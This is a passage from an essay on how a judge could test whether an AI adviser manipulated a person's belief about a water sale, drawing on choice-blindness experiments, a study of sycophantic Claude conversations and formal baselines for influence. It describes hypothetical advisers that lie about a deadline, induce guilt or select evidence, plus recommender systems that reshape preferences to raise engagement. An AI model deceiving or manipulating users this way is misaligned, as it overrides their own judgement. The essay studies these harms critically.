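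Mara's estimate of future bills is partly like Fred's guess about the boxes. If M* has read every report on every town, the judge can ask what those reports support. Mara's values are different because there is no comparable fact to check them against. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the view that whatever an idealised version of a person would value is valuable for her, but he doubts that there is a single idealised version to consult.

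One of his cases involves a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too would call that brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Whether his idealised self agrees with the altruist or the egoist depends on whether idealised reflection includes reading the novel. The judge has to decide that first, and deciding it comes close to deciding whether the novel is manipulative, which is the question the test was supposed to settle.

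Giving M* every fact doesn't avoid the problem. Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would need a mind far beyond any human's, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the real Joe can't understand. If Joe prefers a world of happy puppies, it is hard to say whether he is making a terrible mistake or galaxy Joe has become alien to him. The same doubt arises with animals, since few people would decide whether to put their dog down by asking what a version of it with a galaxy-sized brain would want.

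The order of reflection may matter as well. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may become a different person from someone who does the reverse, even if both eventually read and experience the same things. The judge also has to choose where reflection starts. If the adviser taught Mara to distrust her local paper, someone reflecting from M₁ may dismiss reports that someone reflecting from M₀ would take seriously.

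Mara can't settle the matter by choosing her own procedure either. She may be as torn between procedures as she is about the sale, and her present choice could be a mistake. The judge can't simply use the procedure that an idealised Mara would choose, because he would first need to know how to idealise her. It also isn't enough that she would endorse the procedure after going through it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well believe the brainwashing showed him the truth.

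Even a well-defined procedure could reach a conclusion that nobody wants. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that his friend would be free to reject that self. He thinks people partly create their values by choosing, and can treat imagined versions of themselves as advisers without having to obey them. If he is right, the judge can't overrule Mara merely by showing that an idealised Mara would disagree with her.

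The idealised test can still be useful in a modest form. Carlsmith notes that different idealised selves may agree on many things even if they disagree on others. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. The judge could consider several reasonable ways for Mara to reflect, starting from both M₀ and M₁, and rely on an answer only if nearly all of them lead to it.

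Yudkowsky offers a second limit, based on the distance between an idealised wish and the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people helping a friend should not go beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept her answer.

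Yudkowsky also gives a distant self more power to forbid than to command. If people in the far future might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today understands, that is a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but not a reason to make everyone eat it. Without this asymmetry, an influencer could easily abuse the rule by claiming that the target would thank it if she were wise enough. The judge should ignore that defence unless Mara would accept the reasons once someone explained them to her.

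### The three endorsers and the three versions

The table shows how each test applies to Mara, assuming she had asked for help making up her mind and that her standards did not change during the conversations.

| Endorser | What she judges | Version A: all the evidence | Version B: true but selected | Version C: guilt and false urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, looking back | Belief | Endorses | Probably endorses, unless she looks up the other towns | Uncertain |
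| M₁, looking back | Method | Endorses | Uncertain | Probably rejects |
| M₀, in advance | Belief, before hearing any evidence | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| M₀, in advance | Belief, given what she would hear and how it was chosen | Endorses, if the evidence is strong enough | Rejects | Rejects |
| M₀, in advance | Method | Endorses | Rejects | Rejects |
| M*, idealised | Belief | Endorses, if the evidence is strong enough | Depends on the full evidence | Depends on the full evidence |
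| M*, idealised | Method | Endorses | Probably rejects | Rejects |

The idealised test of the belief can clear an adviser who lied but happened to be right. If the full evidence supports 83%, M* will believe that in every version, including version C, where the adviser persuaded Mara with an invented deadline. To identify version C as manipulation, a judge has to ask M* about the method. That is a process test again, using Mara's standards instead of a philosopher's.

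Suppose that in the third week of version B the adviser also persuaded Mara that a good adviser hides the other side from people who find decisions hard. M₁ would then endorse the method, and so might any idealised self that started from her, but M₀ would not. If only the adviser's own influence changed Mara's mind about the method, the judge should go by M₀, provided that somebody recorded her view. If Mara had reached the same opinion after years of helping indecisive friends, it would be much harder to say why her earlier view should count for more.

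## Asking people whether they endorse a changed belief

The judge applies the outcome test by showing Mara, as she is now, what the adviser did and asking whether she stands by her belief. Her answer is useful only if she can tell what she believes and why, and several well-known experiments suggest that people are worse at this than they think.

### Explaining one's own choices

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they talked about differences between the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson argued that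 people explain their own reactions roughly as an outsider would, by naming a cause that sounds plausible. Mara might say that the figures from other towns convinced her, even if guilt was the main cause.

Later researchers have challenged this conclusion. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings case because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices, for example between homes to rent, and then described how they had made them. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices. People's descriptions were often highly accurate, and more accurate than those of informed observers. The observers also did fairly well, so some of this accuracy may come from general knowledge of how people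 choose, or from remembering one's own past choices.

These studies tested whether people know how they weigh the features of their options. Mara may know how much she cares about low bills compared with public ownership and still not know that a message in the second week made her trust the buyer.

### Defending opinions they never gave

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to test people's explanations in cases where the experimenter knows the explanations are wrong. In their first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the explanation. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they typically gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

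The same trick works with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page. This revealed statements with the opposite meaning, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

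The experimenter asked each person to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three had been reversed. Participants spotted about 41% of the reversals immediately, and 69% of them missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged which side each recorded explanation supported. They found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

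Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick at the end of the session, so they could not test whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling anyone. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political proposals on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, and participants accepted about half of the false answers as their own. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

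People's ratings hardly changed on answers that the software had left alone. When people had accepted a false answer and only confirmed it, their later rating was about 20 points closer to it on a 100-point scale, in the combined estimates from both experiments. A week later, the shift was still about 10 points. If they had also explained why they held the opinion, the shift was about 30 points at first and 20 after a week. In the second experiment, people's ratings after a week were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer for 47% of the false answers they had accepted, compared with 17% of the unaltered answers.

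The researchers randomly assigned people to explain or just confirm their answers, but the participants decided which false answers to accept. Those who had to explain corrected more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have been about subjects they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no significant difference. Even so, the result suggests that asking Mara to justify her 83% before she has seen the case against it could strengthen the belief the judge is trying to test.

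### What the swaps do and don't show

Participants may have noticed more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they chose between photographs or faces. The pupils widened more after a swap, whether or not people reported it, and some people said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. People may stay silent because they think they pressed the wrong key, don't want to embarrass the experimenter or don't care which picture they chose.

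Wu's experiment with AI-written text supports the same conclusion. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice, but the software had sometimes swapped it for the other answer. They reported only 9% of 200 swaps, but 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

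Reluctance to speak up probably doesn't explain everything. Hall and colleagues asked participants increasingly direct questions after the session, showed them the trick and let them say whether they had suspected anything. This raised the share of reversals detected by only about 4 percentage points. Not wanting to contradict the experimenter also doesn't easily explain why people's opinions had shifted a week later.

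How often people correct altered answers depends on the setting. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments in the United States. Voters corrected 12% of the altered answers when the researchers used a paper trick, but 41% when they used a computer-based procedure. One suggested reason is that people know computers malfunction but don't expect the answers on a paper form to change, so someone who sees an answer in her own handwriting has to conclude either that she believes it or that she made a large mistake.

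Deeper commitments may also be harder to move. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants failed to correct 55% of 4,848 altered answers. The researchers then told these participants that they were closer to the candidate they opposed. Of this group, 5% changed their vote, which was not significantly more than the 3.9% of people whose answers had not been altered. The Swedish group's earlier version of the experiment had shifted voting intentions.

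The Argentine participants also reported less confidence in altered answers they had failed to correct than in their real ones. The judge may therefore learn more by asking how confident someone is in a belief than by asking only whether they endorse it. If Mara says she stands by her 83% but is unusually unsure of it, the judge should keep asking.

Philosophers disagree about what has happened to someone who defends a swapped answer. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) compare two interpretations in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* The person may be wrong about what she chose, or her choice may have changed without her noticing. In the first case, her endorsement is a mistake about herself. In the second, it is sincere and accurate, but the experimenter's trick produced the opinion. In either case, her endorsement alone is not reliable evidence that she was freely persuaded.

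### How people rated conversations that misled them

Those experiments lasted a few minutes and used tricks that an AI adviser would not need. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the lead authors worked. They searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment, their term for when a conversation gives a person false beliefs, leads her to value judgements that are not really hers, or gets her to act against her own values.

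The researchers could not read the conversations, for privacy reasons, so they used AI models to sort them. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to disempower the user in each of the three ways. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often.

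Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development. The AI system rarely invented facts. Much more often, it agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, for instance that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against her. The user then built on that agreement and asked for more.

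The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

To find out whether people liked these conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. But they gave a thumbs up much less often than average to conversations with signs that the user had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't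 their own.

Users' statements after they acted follow the same pattern. In one group of about 50 cases, users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories they had come to believe, and most still believed them. In another group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some said things like "it wasn't me".

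This contrast comes partly from the researchers' method, because they used regret as a sign that someone had acted against her values but did not need it to conclude that someone had adopted a false belief. There may also be a real difference, since a message that ruins a relationship produces a visible result within hours, whereas people can reconcile a false belief about a conspiracy with whatever happens next. Mara's belief about water bills is closer to the second case, because bills may not change for a year or more, and by then there will be other explanations for them.

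The study did not establish that Claude manipulated anyone. Many users were looking for agreement and got it, and people chose which conversations to rate. But the study does show that asking Mara whether she was happy with the adviser would probably miss many false beliefs.

### Waiting and asking again

A delay gives temporary pressure time to wear off. In version C, Mara may feel less guilty after a month, and she will know that Friday has passed. If her belief falls back towards 30% without any new evidence, the increase probably depended on a feeling that has faded.

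Some induced changes disappear quickly. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues found that people liked a face more within seconds of being falsely told they had chosen it. Strandberg and colleagues report that this effect was gone a week later. In their own experiments with political opinions, only between a third and a half of the shift disappeared over a week.

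Mara's belief could last even if she didn't come to it fairly. Evidence-based conversations about conspiracy theories had effects that lasted two months, but the effects of a false record of one's own opinion also lasted at least a week. The judge can therefore learn much more if Mara's belief fades than if it lasts. Waiting several weeks is better than waiting one, though the choice-blindness experiments don't show how long would be enough.

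### Showing the strongest opposing case

A belief has not been tested much if the person holding it has never considered a serious objection. Hall and colleagues note that earlier experiments changed people's attitudes by getting them to consider the opposite view. The conspiracy conversations show that detailed counter-evidence can weaken even stubborn beliefs.

The judge should compare Mara's new answer with the one the full evidence supports, rather than only checking whether her belief survives, because sometimes it ought not to. Suppose that in version B the adviser told her about three towns where bills fell and left out the other seven. If bills rose in five of those seven and fell in two, then across all ten towns they rose in five and fell in five. On Mara's original view of how such evidence works, an even split supports neither side, so she should go back to 30%. If bills instead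 fell in four of the seven and rose in three, they fell in seven of the ten towns, and her belief should rise to about 93%. In either case, an answer of 83% would suggest that she isn't responding to the missing towns.

This test can also go wrong if a skilled campaigner against the sale talks Mara out of a belief that she reached fairly. The judge should therefore have somebody check the opposing case for accuracy and keep a copy of it, as the adviser's operator had to do with the adviser's messages. Mara should read the case rather than write it, because arguing for a position can move a person towards it. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment by Janis and King in which people who argued aloud for an estimate moved towards it more than people who did not have to argue.

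### Telling her how she was influenced

The most direct method is to show Mara what the adviser did. In version C, the judge would tell her there was no Friday deadline. In version B, he would tell her that the adviser had looked for towns where bills fell. By the earlier calculation, that information should lower her confidence from 83% to about 41% before she hears about any other town.

If she gives up the belief, it probably depended on something she did not know about, though she might also reject a sound belief because she is angry with the adviser. If she keeps it, she may have considered what happened and decided that the belief still holds, or she may have kept it out of inertia. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief outlasts the evidence for it. In a typical experiment, researchers give people feedback on how well they did at a task and then admit that they made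 it up. People often still rate their ability partly according to the feedback. One explanation is that they have already thought of reasons why the feedback would be true, and the admission doesn't remove those reasons.

The second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues gives weak evidence of the same thing. Some participants rejected the false answer and put their own back. Among those who had been asked to explain their answers, the longer they had spent on the question, the further their later ratings moved towards the answer they had rejected, by about four points for every extra 39 seconds or so. People who were unsure to begin with may have taken longer, so the time may not have caused the shift. But correcting a false answer doesn't seem to remove its influence completely.

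The choice-blindness experiments don't show how well disclosure works, because Hall and colleagues didn't measure attitudes again after explaining the trick, and Strandberg and colleagues explained it only after the last rating. Their results still give the judge a rough benchmark. If a false record with no argument behind it can leave a shift of 10 to 20 points after a week, a leftover shift of that size in Mara's belief is weak evidence that she endorses it.

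### A protocol for Mara

The judge could put these methods together as follows.

1. **Ask for her present belief.** Mara gives her estimate and her confidence in it on three separate days, using the same wording as the original record. The judge does not ask for reasons or show her the 30% yet. He tells her in writing that people often change such answers and that nobody will mind if she does.
2. **Wait four weeks.** Mara stops using the adviser for questions about the sale and notes what else she reads. The judge then collects three more ratings.
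3. **Show her the opposing case.** She reads the strongest accurate case against the sale, including whatever evidence the adviser left out. The judge asks for new ratings a few days later.
4. **Show her what the adviser did.** She sees the log with the false statements and the selection of evidence marked, what the operator wanted, and her original 30%. She rates the belief again and says separately whether she accepts the method.
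5. **Ask for her reasons.** The judge crosses out any reason that rests on something now known to be false, and asks whether the others would have been enough to convince her.
6. **Ask again a month later.** This gives any anger at the adviser time to fade too.

The judge asks for three ratings in each of the first two steps because one answer is too noisy. With the figures used earlier, a fall from 83% to 60% could be chance if Mara answered once each time, but it would be larger than ordinary error if she answered three times before and three times after.

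Mara hears the opposing case before she learns that the deadline was false, so that she can consider the case while she still trusts the adviser. If she learned about the deadline first, she might turn against the sale out of resentment, and the judge could not tell whether the evidence had persuaded her.

In version A, Mara should stay near 83%, because she has already heard most of the opposing case and would object to nothing in the log. In version B, her belief should move at the third step to the level the full evidence supports. In version C, it may fall during the wait, and the disclosure should remove any remaining effect of the guilt and the deadline.

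Suppose that in version C she still says 83% after the fourth step. At the fifth, she might explain that she has since read an independent study of water prices. That would be a good reason to hold the belief now, although it would not excuse the lie. Or she might say that the buyer would surely have left eventually, with or without a deadline. In that case she has probably found a new argument to protect the old conclusion, and the judge should not count her answer as an endorsement.

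The full protocol takes more than two months, and Mara can refuse any part of it. If the council is about to vote on the sale, the judge should tell her about the false deadline immediately. That would disrupt the order of the test, but it would be wrong to let her act on a lie to get a cleaner measurement.

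## The counterfactual test: what the person would have believed otherwise

Even if Mara answers every question honestly, the judge may not know how much of her belief came from the adviser. She might have reached 83% anyway by reading the local paper. The counterfactual test depends on what she would have believed without talking to the adviser, which nobody observed because she did talk to it.

Her starting point of 30% isn't a good substitute. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a similar problem with harm in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They consider a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. The simplest comparison is with the person as she was beforehand, but people change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good. A news service that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs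 every day. So the judge has to describe a situation that never happened, and there are several to choose from.

### Three baselines

In the **no-contact** case, the adviser never speaks to Mara, and she does nothing else instead. Suppose she would then have ignored the sale and stayed at 30%.

If the adviser is replaced by ordinary influence, Mara gets her information where people in her town usually do. In the earlier example, that would have taken her to 60%.

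**A neutral source.** Mara spends the same three weeks with a source that gives her the same facts, tells her how it chose them and doesn't care what she concludes. In version A she would reach 83%, because she would hear the same evidence. By the earlier calculations, she would reach 41% in version B and stay at 30% in version C.

| Baseline | Version A: all the evidence | Version B: true but selected | Version C: guilt and false urgency |
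|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 53 points | 53 points | 53 points |
| Ordinary influence | 23 points | 23 points | 23 points |
| Neutral source | 0 points | 42 points | 53 points |

The table shows how many points of Mara's change would count as the result of the influence under each baseline. Compared with no contact or ordinary influence, the adviser moved her equally far in all three versions, so those baselines measure how much difference the adviser made but can't separate a fair hearing from an invented deadline. Comparison with the neutral source shows how much difference the adviser's methods made, which is closer to what the protection forbids. The judge probably needs to consider both, since an adviser could use terrible methods on someone who would have reached the same belief anyway.

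The ordinary influences in the baseline can themselves be manipulative. Suppose the buyer owns the local paper, which would have told Mara the same lie about a Friday deadline. She would have reached 83% without the adviser, so measured against this baseline the adviser had no effect, even though its lie is the one that persuaded her. Likewise, if two people independently poison someone's drink, each can point out that the victim would have died anyway. The judge can remove other people's manipulation from the baseline too, but must then judge the paper as well as the adviser.

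If the adviser has talked to half the town, Mara's neighbours may favour the sale because of it. A baseline that removes only her own conversations would still include its influence on them, and so would understate the adviser's effect. The judge should usually ask what Mara would have believed if the adviser had talked to no one in town.

The neutral source is hard to specify. "The same facts" could mean the three towns the adviser mentioned or all ten it knew about, and these can lead to very different beliefs. As the surgeon's case showed, no wording is entirely neutral either. A reasonable compromise is for the source to give both the number of towns whose bills fell and the number whose bills didn't.

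### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

People who design AI systems have tried to write such baselines as formulas. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to define an AI that people could always correct. He thought it should increase people's power to get what they want. But an AI with only that goal might change what they want, if this made them more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied its score by a measure of how little it had changed their values:

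score(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, or how it acts in each situation, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. V stands for the person's values, so P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values she might have if the AI follows π. The function sim is 1 if the probability distributions under the two policies are identical and approaches 0 as they overlap less. Harms suggests e^(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

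Suppose there is a 70% chance that Mara would care more about public ownership than about low bills if the adviser did nothing, and a 30% chance after its conversations with her. Then D = 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34, and the similarity is 0.71, so the adviser loses 29% of its score. This is a penalty rather than a ban, because the adviser would still score higher than by doing nothing if the change made Mara more than about 40% more powerful.

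The penalty is the same whether the adviser changed Mara's values with lies or with a good discussion of political philosophy. Harms acknowledges this and calls the measure crude for that reason. The penalty also discourages the AI from protecting people against others. If Mara would join a cult unless the AI intervened, the AI would be penalized for talking her out of it, because that would move her away from the baseline.

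Harms later found a serious mistake in the part of the formula that defines power and abandoned the whole formula. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison with doing nothing, so the arguments about that comparison still matter.

### The objection from true facts

The main objection comes from Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Telling someone a fact can change what she wants, so a rule against any departure from the baseline seems to forbid giving information. If Mara wants to go to a shop that the AI knows is closed, the AI would not be allowed to tell her.

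Harms replied in the comments that his rule concerns ultimate values, not plans. The AI may tell him that the shop is closed, because that changes only his plan and not what he wants. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also describes driving home through a small town and learning that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, but he still wanted to get home and judged possible outcomes the same way as before.

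Byrnes partly conceded the point and edited his post to say he may have overstated his case. He still can't use Harms's rule in his own work, because he doesn't know how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

The reply works well for shops and roads, but less well when someone doesn't know which of her values are ultimate. Mara may care about public ownership for its own sake, or only because she expects public companies to charge less. If she cares about it only because of prices, evidence about bills would change a plan, which is allowed under the rule. If she cares about it for its own sake, the same evidence might lead her to care less about ownership, which would count against the adviser. The judge could ask her whether she would still prefer a public utility if a private one charged the same and served everyone equally well, but she may never have thought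 about it.

The rule may also forbid too much. Stories about pigs can be true, and people sometimes come to care about animals because they learn what happens to the animals. Many of these people would call this learning rather than manipulation. An AI that followed Harms's rule would have to avoid such conversations even with someone who wanted to think the question through.

The protection covers beliefs as well as values, but comparing Mara's values does not protect her beliefs. If the adviser invented figures for other towns, her estimate of her bills and her plans for the vote would change, but her ultimate values would not. Any penalty would have to come from the other half of the formula, because people with false beliefs are worse at getting what they want. A judge who wants to protect beliefs needs a baseline in which Mara learns the true facts, such as one where she hears from the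 neutral source.

### How long the AI does nothing

Harms's baseline also depends on how long we imagine the AI doing nothing. If it does nothing for years, its owners will probably replace it with another AI. If that replacement would have gradually changed everyone's values, the real AI would score better by making the same changes, because they are part of the baseline.

To avoid this, Harms suggests imagining that the AI freezes only for a moment. The judge would compare Mara's values now with what they would be if the adviser had done nothing for the last minute or day. But this barely penalizes gradual influence. Suppose the adviser takes 21 days to lower the chance that she puts public ownership first from 70% to 30%, in equal daily steps, and the judge compares each day with the previous one. Each day's similarity score is above 0.999, and multiplying all 21 scores together gives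 about 0.98, compared with 0.71 for the same change in a single step. A judge should therefore use a baseline from before the first conversation, even though an earlier baseline requires more guesswork.

### Comparing with a random recommender

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, can increase engagement by making users easier to please, much as an AI can under hindsight scoring. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure and discourage this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

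Some researchers who study recommender systems start with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the system's designers are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate. Ideally, a safe shift would be the one a person would go through if she could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the changes that would occur if a recommender showed her items at random, which they call natural preference shifts.

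The researchers describe a person's preferences as a list of numbers, and her engagement with an item is the product of its features and her preferences. In slightly simplified notation, the distance between her actual and natural preferences is:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ]

Here xₜ is the item she chose at time t, uₜ is her preferences then under the real system, and nₜ is what her preferences would have been under the random one. E is the average over chance. Suppose the system has taught Mara to like angry opinion pieces about the water company, so that each is worth 0.8 to her when it would otherwise have been worth 0.2. Each piece she reads adds 0.6 to the distance, so ten add 6.

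A designer can also build the comparison into the system's goal:

E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·nₜ)]

The system gets credit for items Mara likes now, items she would have liked with her original preferences (u₀), and items she would have liked with her natural preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. The system can still create a taste and then satisfy it, but it gets much less credit for doing so.

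Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. One system maximised immediate engagement. A second used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximise engagement over time, and a third did the same with the extra terms in its goal. The table shows how well each system's recommendations scored against three sets of preferences.

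| System | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its recommendations if it hadn't changed their preferences. The extra terms reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to their original and natural preferences.

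In practice, a designer would have to estimate the natural preferences from people's clicks. When the researchers did this with a model trained on past choices, the ordinary long-term system scored 2.05 by natural preferences instead of its true −1.09. It still scored below the system with the extra terms. A judge who relies on an estimated baseline may therefore underestimate how far an influencer moved people, even if the judge can tell which of two influencers moved them further.

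The researchers had also set up the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's preferences. Real preferences are more complicated than the simulated ones. The researchers expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, while the simulated users only had beliefs about what the system would show them.

A random baseline makes more sense for a feed of videos than for an adviser, because an adviser that answered questions at random would be useless. Random selection also isn't necessarily neutral. If the buyer paid for most of the articles about the water sale, a random sample of them would favour the sale.

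In 2024 Carroll and other researchers compared eight ways to define what an AI should do when it can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. One of them allows a policy π only if

U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(π₀) for every θ

where each θ is a set of preferences the person could have, and U_θ is how good the result is by those preferences. In other words, none of the people Mara might become should think that she would have been better off if the AI had done nothing. An adviser that explains her water bill would pass. One that turned her from a supporter of public ownership into an opponent would probably fail, because her old self would object, even if the new one was delighted. This would protect her well against brainwashing, but would also block many changes that people are glad to have made. The researchers found that all eight definitions either allowed unwanted influence or were too cautious.

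### Removing the reward for changing a belief

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove any benefit an AI gets from changing a belief, rather than penalising it for the change.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. In simplified notation, they score an action a as follows:

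score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

U is the AI's ordinary reward, Z is the delicate part, and ā is some default action, such as staying silent. Z_ā is the state Z would have been in after the default action. So the AI gets credit for everything its action achieves, except what it achieves by changing the delicate part.

Suppose the adviser earns 10 points if Mara supports the sale and 1 point if it helps her understand her water bill. She has a 30% chance of supporting the sale by default and an 83% chance if the adviser spends its time arguing for it. With an ordinary reward, arguing is worth 8.3 points and helping with the bill is worth 4 (3 from the 30% chance of support and 1 for the help). With the path-specific reward, the score is calculated as if Mara's belief had stayed at its default. Arguing is then worth 3 points and helping is still worth 4, so the adviser helps with the bill.

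This avoids the objection from true facts because the adviser may tell Mara anything, including facts that change her mind, but gets no reward for changing it. The formula still allows the adviser to influence her by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while different influences push them in different directions. This seems less likely if most of a town gets its information from one adviser, because its accidental biases would all push the same way.

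An adviser that doesn't benefit from changing Mara's beliefs may also have little reason to correct her mistakes. A comment on Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could try to get people to understand the evidence fully without trying to influence their conclusions. The adviser in version A might have been designed like that.

Designers can use the formula to decide what to reward, but a judge can't easily use it to measure what happened. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The judge would need to know what would have happened if Mara had received the adviser's messages but her beliefs had developed as though she hadn't, and no experiment can arrange that. He would have to rely on a causal model of how the messages, her beliefs and her actions affect one another.

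### From an average to one person

A randomised trial can measure the adviser's effect on a group without such a model. Suppose researchers find 2,000 people who oppose the sale and choose half at random to talk to the adviser for three weeks. At the end, 60% of those who talked to it favour the sale, compared with 25% of those who didn't. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should otherwise have been similar, so the adviser raised support by about 35 percentage points.

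But Mara's case is about one person. Suppose she was in the trial, talked to the adviser and came to favour the sale. The judge wants to know how likely it is that she would still oppose the sale if she hadn't talked to the adviser. The trial doesn't settle this, because nobody saw the same person both with and without the adviser. There are four kinds of people, and the table shows two ways that every 100 people could be divided among them.

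| Kind of person | With the adviser | Without the adviser | If nobody is put off | If as many as possible are put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes round anyway | Favours the sale | Favours the sale | 25 | 0 |
| Persuaded | Favours the sale | Opposes it | 35 | 60 |
| Put off | Opposes it | Favours the sale | 0 | 25 |
| Unmoved | Opposes it | Opposes it | 40 | 15 |

Both divisions fit the trial exactly. In each of them, 60 people favour the sale with the adviser and 25 favour it without.

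Let a be the number of people out of 100 who would favour the sale with or without the adviser. The adviser persuaded the other 60 − a people who favour it after advice, so the chance that the adviser made the difference for a given convert is (60 − a)/60. Only 25 people favour the sale without the adviser, so a can't be more than 25, and the chance is at least 35/60, or 58%. If a is 0, the chance is 100%. Narrowing this range any further from the trial would require an additional assumption.

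In general, if a share x of people favour the sale with the adviser and a smaller share y favour it without, the chance that the adviser made the difference for a convert is at least (x − y)/x and at most the smaller of (1 − y)/x and 100%. The minimum is above one half only if the adviser more than doubles the share who favour the sale.

If the judge could assume that the adviser never puts anyone off, the answer would be exactly 58%, but that assumption is probably false. In the experiment on AI responses described earlier, about a fifth of participants moved away from the AI's position, though some of that was noise. If the adviser put off 10 of the 25 people who would have come round by themselves, then 15 would come round either way, and the adviser would have persuaded the other 45 of the 60 converts, or 75%. Putting people off makes the adviser responsible for a larger share of its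 converts because the number of people who would favour the sale without the adviser is fixed. The more of them it puts off, the fewer of its converts would have agreed anyway.

The true range is a little wider because the trial only estimates the two shares. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the minimum is about 53% to 63%. With 100 in each group, it would be about 39% to 71%.

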